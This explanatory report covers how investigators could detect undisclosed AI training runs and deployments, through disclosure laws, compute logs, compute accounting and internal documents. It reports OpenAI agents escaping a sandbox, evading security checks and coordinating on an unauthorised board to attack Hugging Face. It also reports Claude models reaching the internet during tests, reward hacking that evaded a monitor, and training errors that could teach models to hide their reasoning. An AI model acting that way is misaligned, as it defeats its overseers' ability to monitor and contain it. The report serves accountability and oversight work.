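# Evidence for investigating undisclosed training runs and deployments at AI developers

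## What counts as an undisclosed training run or deployment?

For an investigator, a training run or deployment is undisclosed when the developer owed someone information about it and either withheld it or gave a false account. The information may have been due to a regulator, the company's own board or the public. AI developers must now give public authorities some information about their most powerful models, and must make some of it public. California's law took effect in January 2026, the European Union has its own rules, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. No regulator or court appears to have found that a leading developer concealed a training run.

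Secrecy is a much wider thing. Developers keep most of their work secret most of the time, and mostly they have every right to.

### From training to release

A model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which are set by training. In the first phase, pretraining, the developer feeds text, images or other data through thousands of specialised chips. The model repeatedly predicts what comes next in the data, and software adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The developer then fine-tunes the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. During training, the system saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at a given moment. A training run is any computing job, or linked series of jobs, that sets or changes the weights, including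 fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Lawmakers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. The thresholds in force are 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in California. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 in an hour, so 10^26 FLOP takes roughly 70 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). A cluster of 100,000 such chips would reach the EU threshold in just under three days and the California threshold in about 29.

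Staff test checkpoints during and after training, including for dangerous skills such as hacking. They often do this in a sandbox, a computing environment with no route to the open internet. Internal deployment comes next, when the company's own staff and software use the model for work such as writing code or running experiments, sometimes long before release and sometimes with no release planned. External deployment is use by anyone else.

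An outsider can miss every one of these stages. Someone who sees a busy data centre cannot easily tell a new training run from ordinary customer use. Developers keep test results on their own servers, and internal use has no customers to notice it. Even an external deployment can be hard to notice, because a developer can give a model to a few partners under confidentiality terms, or modify the model behind a product without changing the product's name.

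### The four facts

A charge, which in this area usually means a civil complaint by an attorney general, may need up to four facts:

1. The training run or deployment took place.
2. A duty to disclose covered it, for that developer and on that date.
3. The developer did not disclose it, or misdescribed it.
4. Responsible people knew, if the law in question requires knowledge.

Proving that a training run took place may be easier than proving that the developer had to disclose it and did not. Electricity records might show that a cluster ran at full capacity for a month, but they would not show whether the law required disclosure. Non-disclosure is also hard to prove, because some filings are confidential and a regulator may hold a report that no journalist can see.

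### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is the model for the other two state laws. Those are New York's RAISE Act, as rewritten by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, and Illinois's SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The EU's AI Act takes a different approach.

| Law | Compute threshold | Start | Deadline for incident reports | Maximum penalty |
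|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2026 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027 | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | January 1, 2027; framework and audits January 1, 2028 | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
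| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP (presumption of systemic risk) | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's threshold applies to the total compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pretraining and 3 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore a "frontier model", even though neither job exceeds the threshold on its own. An investigator who looks only for single jobs above the threshold would miss this model.

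SB 53 places its heavier duties on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including affiliates. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. Before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that includes summaries of their risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying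 out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escaping its developer's control.

Nothing in that list obliges a developer to announce that it has started a training run. "Deploy", in all three state laws, means making the model available to a third party, and even that does not count if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could train a model past 10^26 FLOP, use it in-house for a year and never owe the public a transparency report on it. The quarterly summary is the one routine filing that reaches such a model, and it attaches to assessments, so a company that assessed nothing would have nothing to summarise. (It would then have to answer for its framework, which must describe how it assesses the risks of internal use.)

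The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller ones must also report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

New York's version is slightly stricter. The state office must agree to any alternative schedule for internal-use summaries, and it may add reporting requirements by rule. A large developer also needs a current disclosure statement on file to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, and the penalty for not having one is $1,000 a day. The statement lists the company's names, offices, owners and contact people, but not its models or training runs. The law's maximum penalties were once much higher, at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

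Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois act on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, which calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits. The audits matter most for detection because they give an outside auditor with no financial interest in the developer yearly, unredacted access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the framework and audit duties begin only in 2028. The statute sets no later start date for incident reports or the ban on false statements, so on a plain reading those start in 2027 with the rest of the act.

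EU law comes closest to requiring developers to declare a training run. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and so to carry systemic risk, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will, according to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. A provider can learn this before training ends because developers allocate computing power in advance, according to Recital 112, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission but the Commission learns of the model, it may designate the model itself, under the wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Article 101 of the Act allows fines only for providers that acted intentionally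 or negligently.

### Secrecy, delay, carelessness and concealment

Silence about a run can have several explanations, and the law treats them very differently.

An undisclosed training run or deployment may be lawful. The model may fall below the threshold, or disclosure duties may not apply because no third party has the model. A developer may also redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Under SB 53 it must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, so far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years, which an investigator can request. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so a reporter who finds no public trace of a model has not shown that the company failed to tell the state.

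A disclosure may be late, as when a developer reports on day 20 under a 15-day rule, even though the state now has the information. Lateness depends on when the period began. California counts from the day the developer discovers the incident, and a company could dispute when it "discovered" something that three engineers had seen in a log. New York and Illinois also start the period when the developer learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, so a developer gains less by having the facts and avoiding the conclusion.

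A developer may fail to disclose a training run through carelessness. Suppose a team applies more reinforcement learning to last year's model, nobody updates the running total of compute, and the model passes 10^26 FLOP without anyone at the company noticing. The state penalty clauses for failing to publish or report don't require that the developer knew. They only scale the penalty to the severity of the violation. So an honest mistake also appears to be a violation, though probably one with a small penalty.

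Deliberate concealment means that someone knew the information was due and chose to withhold it. Intent does not raise California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, though a court would presumably consider it when judging severity. Proof of intent matters more outside these statutes, where lying to investigators or destroying evidence can be a separate crime. Deliberate concealment is also the hardest of the four facts to prove from machine records, because a log of chip use does not show what an executive understood.

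### When the statement is the violation

A developer with no duty to disclose a model can still break the law by making false or misleading statements about it. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about how much catastrophic risk their frontier models carry or what they do to control that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about how they implement or comply with their own frameworks. Both bans apply even when no filing is due. New York and Illinois copied both bans.

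Suppose a company trains a model purely for internal use and lawfully announces nothing. A newspaper then asks, and an executive replies that none of the company's models could help anybody build a biological weapon, even though an internal assessment from the month before concluded that one of them could. That reply is probably a violation. A false denial unrelated to catastrophic risk or the framework, such as "we aren't training anything at the moment", might well fall outside the ban.

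The statutes excuse a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed a false statement may therefore get no protection if a glance at the company's own test results would have shown it was false. This route is attractive to an investigator because the statement is public and dated, so the remaining task is to find the internal record that contradicts it.

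SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, and some of those laws make a similar distinction. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that leaving out a fact can support a claim under the securities regulator's rule against misleading statements if the omission makes something the company said misleading, but that pure silence does not.

Published promises can matter in the same way, since a large developer that does not comply with its own framework is liable for a penalty. In September 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking such a promise. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and has not done so. This is an allegation by an advocacy group, not a finding.

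### The internal model of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the incident to California, because the state's AI law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

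The text of the statute is less clear-cut. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth requires none of these and covers a frontier model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The exclusion is narrow, applying to an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". According to KQED, OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, and a lawyer for the state could argue that a hacking test does not test whether a model will deceive OpenAI's monitors. There is some evidence to support this argument. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an independent assessment by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, found that the agents evaded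 automated security checks at both companies.

OpenAI would have a decent defense, because slipping past a check is not obviously deception and the state would need to link the episode to a risk on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. KQED may well be right about the outcome, but its reasoning leaves out the part of the definition that a prosecutor would start with.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong. By September he was calling it a mistake that the law had not covered the hack (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California, so their laws will have the same uncertainty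 going into 2027.

In Europe, the obstacle is that the duty to report serious incidents, in Article 55 of the AI Act, applies once a provider places a model on the market, as The Next Web notes. OpenAI described the main driver of the intrusion as an internal research model, which it had never placed on the market. Other parts of the Act also depend on market placement. The definition of "provider", as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, refers to a body that develops a model and places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

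This is hard to reconcile with Recital 112, which expects notification before training has finished. The two are consistent if the early notice is for models intended for customers. A model that the company never intends to sell then seems exempt from both the notice requirement and the incident rule, however large it is. It is debatable whether the exclusion covers a model that staff have relied on for months of ordinary work, since "research, development or prototyping" is a strained description of that. The exclusion also may not cover everything in the July incident. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and KQED distinguishes that model from the pre-release one, which suggests that customers already had access to it.

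KQED also points out that only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have publicly disclosed containment failures, and that silence from the others does not mean they have had none. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had predicted that California would learn of violations from media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

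## What do compute logs and other system records show?

System records can often prove that a large training run took place and show roughly how big it was, but they are much weaker evidence of its purpose. A company that trains a model on thousands of chips needs software to assign the chips, find broken ones, save the results and pay the bills. These programs routinely write records, so a secret project leaves mostly the same files as an announced one. The developer or its cloud provider holds nearly all of these files.

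### What a training run leaves behind

An engineer starts a run by submitting a job to a scheduler, the program that shares out a cluster's chips. The scheduler records who submitted the job, which project it belongs to, how many machines it received, when it started and stopped, and whether it crashed. Big runs rarely appear as one entry, because chips fail and staff restart the job from its last checkpoint. After three months, a single training run may have hundreds of entries. An investigator has to link them, usually by matching the project name and the checkpoint that each job loaded.

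Monitoring software samples every chip's power draw, temperature, memory use and activity. This telemetry shows that the chips were busy, but it does not reliably show how much arithmetic they did. The standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip is the share of time in which some program was running on it, so the reading can be close to 100% even if the chip spends most of that time waiting for data from other chips.

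Researchers follow a run through an experiment tracker, a database of its settings and progress. The tracker usually holds the size of the model, the amount of data processed so far and the loss, which measures how badly the model is predicting. If an investigator could have only one record, this would probably be the one to ask for. A loss that falls steadily for weeks is hard to explain except by training, and the other entries allow a separate estimate of compute. For a standard language model that uses all its weights on every input, the usual approximation is:

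FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, regardless of how the company publicly describes the model.

Checkpoints are even stronger evidence that training happened. If one checkpoint descends from another and their weights differ, something changed the weights in between. But companies routinely delete most intermediate checkpoints to save space, so a missing checkpoint means little on its own. At two bytes each, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes, and the extra data needed to resume training takes up several times more.

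Investigators can also use data manifests, code commits and cloud bills. A data manifest lists the datasets that went into a run, with their versions and proportions. Code commits are dated, signed-off changes to the company's software. Many trackers store the identifier of the commit behind each run, which lets an investigator recover the exact program. Cloud bills have the advantage of coming from an outside company, but they don't necessarily show how much computing was done. A customer that reserves 10,000 chips for a year pays for them whether or not it uses them.

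### What a deployment leaves behind

To deploy a model, a company has to put a copy of the weights on servers and give somebody permission to use it. Access grants list the people and software accounts that could reach the model and when each gained access. Who owns each account matters because the state laws count only access by third parties as deployment. Software accounts deserve as much attention as human ones, since automated agents may use an internal model far more heavily than any employee does.

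The serving configuration is the file that determines which checkpoint the servers load, how many chips they use, which product name the model appears under and which safety filters apply. It's the natural place to look for evidence that a company swapped the model behind a product without renaming it. Usage logs record the requests the servers received. For AI agents, the fullest usage log is a transcript, which records the agent's actions, tool use and written reasoning. Release approvals record who agreed to the deployment and on what conditions.

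Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company first used its Claude Mythos Preview model internally, for coding and other work, and later opened it to a small set of customers. Access grants for a model deployed this way should show two start dates, and any duty under California law to publish a transparency report would probably depend on the later one.

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove | Who holds it | How long it usually lasts |
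|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job-scheduler entries | Who ran a job, when, and on how many chips | What the job computed | Developer, or cloud provider if it manages the cluster | Months to years |
| Chip telemetry | That chips were busy, and in what pattern | How much useful arithmetic they did | Developer and data-centre operator | Weeks in full detail, longer as averages |
| Experiment trackers | Model size, data processed, falling loss | That staff entered every run | Developer, sometimes a software vendor | Years, unless someone deletes the project |
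| Checkpoints | That training changed the weights, and what the model can do | Total compute, or who approved the run | Developer | Years for final versions, days to months for the rest |
| Data manifests | Which data staff prepared for a run | That the run used all of it | Developer | Usually as long as the model is in use |
| Code commits | What a program would do, who wrote it and when | That anyone ran it | Developer and any outside code host | Indefinitely, in normal use |
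| Cloud bills | How much capacity the customer bought | Whether and how the customer used it | Cloud provider and developer's finance staff | Several years, for tax and accounting |
| Access grants | Who could use a model, and from when | That they did use it | Developer's security staff | Months to years |
| Serving configurations | Which checkpoint answered requests, and with what safeguards | Who sent the requests | Developer or cloud partner | Years under version control, otherwise until the next change |
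| Usage logs | That people or software used the model, and how much | Use through systems that kept no log | Developer, with partial copies at customers | Often weeks for text, years for billing counts |
| Release approvals | Who agreed to a release, and when | That staff kept to the conditions | Developer's managers, sometimes its board | Years |

The lifetimes in the last column are rough because each company chooses its own settings. Prometheus, a common monitoring program, deletes its measurements after 15 days unless the operator changes the default. The accounting database of Slurm, a common scheduler, keeps finished jobs until an administrator sets a purge date. So an investigator who arrives six months after a suspected run may well find the job entries but not the detailed measurements. California's five-year rule covers the unredacted versions of published documents, not the underlying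 logs.

### Compute accounting

An investigator who suspects a training run but has no entry for it in any tracker or scheduler can still estimate the compute used from the chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) uses the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer consumed on a cluster, and notes that cloud providers can calculate the possible total from data they already hold for billing. The estimate doesn't show how the compute was used, since the same chips could have spent the same month on one large training run, several small ones, or serving a finished model to customers.

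Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, take this a step further by comparing the compute that was available with the uses that the operator declares. They were thinking of rival states checking on each other, but the procedure carries over to a company. With some detail from Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, it runs as follows:

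1. List every cluster that the developer owns or rents, and count the working chips in each.
2. Multiply the chips by the hours they were active. This gives the total supply in chip-hours.
3. Collect the operator's declarations of what it ran, with the model, data and code for each job.
4. Check that the declared jobs really happened. A verifier can do this by re-running short segments of a training run from its saved checkpoints and seeing whether the results match.
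5. Work out how many chip-hours each verified job needed.
6. Subtract those from the supply, and ask whether the remainder is large enough for the suspected run.

For step 4, Scher and Thiergart propose that operators keep a registry of "training transcripts" (distinct from the agent transcripts above). Each entry would hold the checkpoints, data, settings and random seed needed to reproduce a run. They think operators could start keeping these registries within a year, but that re-running the training in a data centre both sides trust is one to five years away. A rival state needs the trusted data centre because it can't expect to read the other side's code. An investigator with a legal right to inspect the code is in an easier position, and Scher and Thiergart say such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

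Step 5 is harder than it looks. A chip's useful output depends on its utilisation, the share of its theoretical peak that it actually delivers, and Baker and colleagues put the range at anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware. They offer three ways to cope:

- Assume that the declared jobs ran efficiently. The verifier divides the operations a job needed by the operations an efficiently run chip performs in an hour, and credits the developer with that many chip-hours and no more.
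- Estimate the total operations from physical measurements such as power draw, then compare that total with the operations in the declared jobs.
- Match each job to an expected physical pattern, such as the rise and fall of its power use, and count the chip-hours that fit.

An investigator could apply the efficiency method to the 200-billion-weight model from earlier, which needed 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, has a peak of 989 teraFLOP per second (one teraFLOP is 10^12 FLOP), so at 40% utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. At that rate, the job should have taken about 8.4 million chip-hours. If the scheduler shows that it occupied 12 million, either the job ran at 28% utilisation or 3.6 million chip-hours went on something else. The discrepancy proves nothing by itself, because low utilisation is common, but it gives the investigator something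 specific to ask the engineers.

This method disadvantages honest companies with inefficient code, because it counts fewer hours than they used. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a utilisation that developers achieve in practice, and say that training runs commonly reach around 50%. Another uncertainty is that chips often calculate the same intermediate result twice during training, because that can be more efficient than storing it, so they perform more operations than the model strictly needs. Scher and Thiergart warn that a developer could hide illicit computing in the difference.

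Compute accounting is more useful for ruling out a large secret run than for proving one. If verified jobs account for nearly all the chip-hours, those clusters did not have enough spare capacity for a large secret run. If many chip-hours are unaccounted for, the cause could be a secret run, but it could also be broken machines, idle time, poor record-keeping or many small unrecorded experiments.

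### Why the list of clusters has to be complete

These checks cover only the clusters on the list. A developer could account for every chip-hour on four listed clusters and train the undisclosed model on a fifth that isn't listed. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task from the search for undeclared jobs on known clusters. They argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. If investigators had a 95% chance of spotting a hidden job on a known cluster but only a 40% chance of finding an unknown cluster, a developer who understood this would use the unknown cluster, and the chance of detection would be about 40%.

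Unexplained time on several clusters may also add up to enough for a large run even when no single cluster has enough, and developers can now spread one run over several sites. Baker and colleagues suggest building in a margin, for example by setting the alarm threshold for each part of the search at half the overall limit.

Investigators have no ready-made list of a developer's hardware to start from. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that US export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on site today. The general record-keeping rules for exports don't require inventory logs either, although approved foreign data centres in one special programme must keep them and report twice a year. Counting serial numbers isn't enough, since smugglers can present inspectors with dummy servers, as a 2026 indictment cited by Avellar and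 Grunewald alleges. They recommend testing that the machines work. In practice, an investigator would probably build the list from purchase ledgers, leases and cloud contracts, then look for physical signs of hardware missing from it.

Much of this would be simpler if the chips produced trustworthy records. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could issue verifiable reports of deployments and of the compute and data a job used. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. A group of such chips could then certify that a model took less than a given number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. Both are research proposals with unsolved security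 problems. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that developers could circumvent the chip-based and sensor-based checks until much more research is done, and no one seems to have measured a miss rate. For any run that has already happened, investigators have to rely on ordinary logs.

### Twenty thousand chips for 90 days

Suppose a developer has one cluster of 20,000 H100 chips and the list is complete. Over 90 days, declared and verified jobs account for 70% of the chip-hours.

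- Supply: 20,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 43.2 million chip-hours.
- Unexplained: 30% of 43.2 million = 12.96 million chip-hours.
- Possible compute: 12.96 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well below California's 10^26. An investigator who stopped here could say that the cluster had the capacity to train an undeclared model large enough for EU law to presume systemic risk.

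The company would presumably reply that no cluster runs perfectly. Suppose it produces maintenance tickets and crash reports that explain half the gap as idle time and failures. That leaves 6.48 million chip-hours unexplained, or about 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below both thresholds. This explanation can be checked, because it implies that an average of 3,000 chips, 15% of the cluster, were out of use over the 90 days. The scheduler's record of unavailable machines should show a similar number, and so should the telemetry if it still exists.

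Even then, the result depends on the utilisation figure.

| Assumed utilisation | Compute in the whole gap (FLOP) | Compute if idle time and failures explain half (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.9 × 10^25 | 0.5 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 1.8 × 10^25 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The remaining half of the gap passes the EU threshold at a utilisation of just over 43%, which is less than the 50% that Baker and colleagues describe as common in training. The calculation also assumes a peak speed of 989 teraFLOP per second, which is the figure for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is about twice as fast with less precise 8-bit numbers. The conclusion that the remaining half is below both thresholds is therefore fragile. To rule out a 10^25 FLOP run on this cluster, the developer would have to explain about 84% of the chip-hours if utilisation was 40%, or 87% if it was 50%.

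California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP is cumulative, so a model that had already used 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed it if the developer spent the whole unexplained 1.8 × 10^25 on training it further. A model trained from scratch would probably fall short, since the entire cluster, running for all 90 days at 40%, would supply only about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The investigator therefore needs to know which checkpoint, if any, the developer continued training during the missing hours.

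The thresholds apply to each model, not to a company's total computing, so a large total doesn't show that any model crossed one. If staff split the 12.96 million chip-hours equally among 300 unrelated experiments, each experiment used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, far below the thresholds.

### What the run was for

Regulators use compute as a proxy for danger because it can be counted, but nobody in this literature thinks it is a very good proxy. Baker and colleagues note that a limit on training FLOP may not capture the harmful capabilities a government cares about, and that more efficient algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given violation. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might produce a mediocre video generator, while a fine-tuning run of 10^23 FLOP on data about dangerous pathogens could matter far more. The fine-tuning run would take about 70,000 chip-hours, or 0.16% of the supply in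 the example, and no compute account is accurate enough to reveal a run that small.

To find out what a run was for, an investigator needs records of its content. The data manifest comes first because it shows what the model learned from. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent is the set of tasks and the reward code, which scores the model's attempts. A task set full of network break-ins is good evidence that the developer was training a model to hack, or at least knew that the training would have that effect. The tests that staff ran on each checkpoint also help, since a team that measures progress on one skill every day probably wants the model to have that skill. Run names and commit messages can help too, but engineers name things carelessly, and a name like "test_final_2" doesn't indicate a run's purpose.

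The checkpoint itself may be the best evidence, because investigators who have it can test what the model does. Those tests can reveal the model's capabilities but not why it was trained. For example, a model trained to find software flaws so that its owner can fix them will also find flaws for an attacker.

### Anthropic's disclosed training error

A developer has admitted that its training departed from its stated practice, in a case where compute records would have been useless. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Safety staff read it for signs of bad intentions. If the reward code also has access to it, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well and conceals what it is doing. In an update to the documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic (2025) said that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought.

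In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed a technical error that had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes (attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected only computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and maths tasks. It had also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was unsure how much the error had changed the way Mythos Preview reasons. It said that the errors it had found in developing the model did not pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that its standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

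This is a rare public example of a gap between what a developer said about its training and what its systems did. The company reported the mistake itself, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that anyone hid a training run. The mistake also doesn't contradict the 2025 statement, which was about a different model.

Anthropic reported that the error affected 8% of episodes in three kinds of task, but did not name the record that exposed it. To calculate that figure, someone must have known which tasks had the faulty code and how many episodes came from each, which suggests that the error was found through the task code and the logs of training episodes. The scheduler entries, telemetry and bills would have looked much the same with or without the error.

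Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that the company could have found the problem with little effort by reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that 100 random samples include none of them is 0.92^100, or about 0.02%. This method would have been much less useful for an earlier error in Opus 4.6, which Redwood Research says affected fewer than 0.01% of samples. Reading 100 samples would have missed that error at least 99% of the time, and even a 95% chance of catching it would have required around 30,000 samples. Redwood Research also proposes a test that works on a larger scale, which is to change only the chain of thought in a stored episode, run the reward code again and check whether the score changes. An outside investigator could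 do the same if given the old code and the old episodes.

Redwood Research counts a third case, in the older Claude Opus 4, but attributes it to Anthropic having been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid such training at all. Logs can show that the reward code received the model's reasoning, but not that the company broke a rule it hadn't settled on.

In a later episode, Anthropic did name the relevant records, which were transcripts of its cybersecurity tests. It began reviewing them on July 23, 2026, and stopped all such tests the same day after finding that Claude may have reached the internet in some of them. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the company had kept at least some evidence for about three months. The same kind of search would also help an investigator looking at training runs, although these transcripts came from tests.

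Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so the search has to be largely automated, and automated searches miss things. When Anthropic tested a key part of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task, the monitor caught about 90% of them. In a second test, a model repeatedly rewrote examples that the monitor had reliably caught, and about 40% of them then fell below the threshold for a serious alert. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against the monitor. An investigator who suspects deliberate concealment should probably give the second result more weight than Anthropic does.

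Investigators also need access records to interpret a transcript. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models in the July disclosure reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. In a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the problem was what the model did next. A log of outgoing connections might look the same in both cases. Investigators could tell whether the connection itself was a fault only from the record of what the testers had permitted.

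## What do internal documents add, and who can demand them?

Internal documents can show why a company trained or deployed a model, what its staff knew about the risks, and who decided not to disclose it. Logs rarely show any of this. State attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), members of Congress and the European Commission can all ask for internal documents, and all sent requests to OpenAI in 2026. None appears to have published a memo or message obtained this way, so the best public examples still come from copyright lawsuits.

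### What staff knew, and when

The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the limits of logs. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, they found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 later joined the attack. But they did not determine when OpenAI became aware of this behaviour. They mainly examined July 7 to 13 and did not review OpenAI's own investigation, although they noted that agents had used unauthorised boards since May.

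Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, claims that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. The agents' transcripts don't show what employees knew, but an engineer's message from June, with a manager's reply, might settle the question.

An investigator trying to find out what a training run was for would probably start with the proposal. Anyone who wants thousands of chips for three months has to persuade a manager to take them from other teams, so someone has usually written down what the model is for and who will use it. Those details can decide whether a disclosure duty applied, since the state laws exempt access given mainly for development or evaluation. If an outside partner has the model, a proposal that forecasts revenue from that partner is good evidence that the access was not mainly for either purpose.

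Risk assessments are evidence of what the company believed at the time, which an investigator can compare with its public statements. Approval forms show who accepted the risk and any conditions they set. Board papers show what executives told the directors, who may have known about the concealment or may have been misled themselves.

Chat messages are often more useful than any of these, since people explain in chat why they left something out of the memo. But they also joke, exaggerate and guess about projects they don't work on, and one engineer's worry doesn't prove that the company's leaders shared it. Many proposed training runs never happen, so an investigator would want both a proposal for a large run and the scheduler entries showing that somebody started it.

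### What the authors found

Developers have mostly not announced which books they trained on, and authors have sued several of them. In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its staff under oath. This process, called discovery, has produced the most detailed public evidence of undisclosed facts about training.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, authors sued Meta in a California federal court over its Llama models. In January 2025, the court unsealed documents that included an internal message about LibGen, a huge online collection of pirated books and papers. A Meta product manager wrote that, after an escalation to "MZ", the generative AI team had approval to use LibGen for Llama 3. The manager thought the data was essential for matching the best competing models. The conditions of the approval included removing files clearly marked as pirated and not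 mentioning LibGen publicly. Staff also warned that press coverage of "a dataset we know to be pirated" could weaken Meta's position with regulators. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that he hadn't really heard of LibGen.

These messages cover why Meta wanted the files, what it knew about their source, and its decision to stay silent. A download log would have shown only that Meta's machines fetched the files, so Meta could have argued that nobody had looked closely at where they came from, or that nobody had got round to publishing a list.

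But the authors lost on the main question. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Meta's training on their books was fair use, mainly because they had offered too little evidence that it harmed the market for those books. A separate claim, about Meta sharing pirated files while it downloaded them, survived. The messages showed that Meta had chosen not to name its source, but not that any law required Meta to disclose it. Equally frank messages about a secret training run would also leave open whether the law required the developer to disclose the run.

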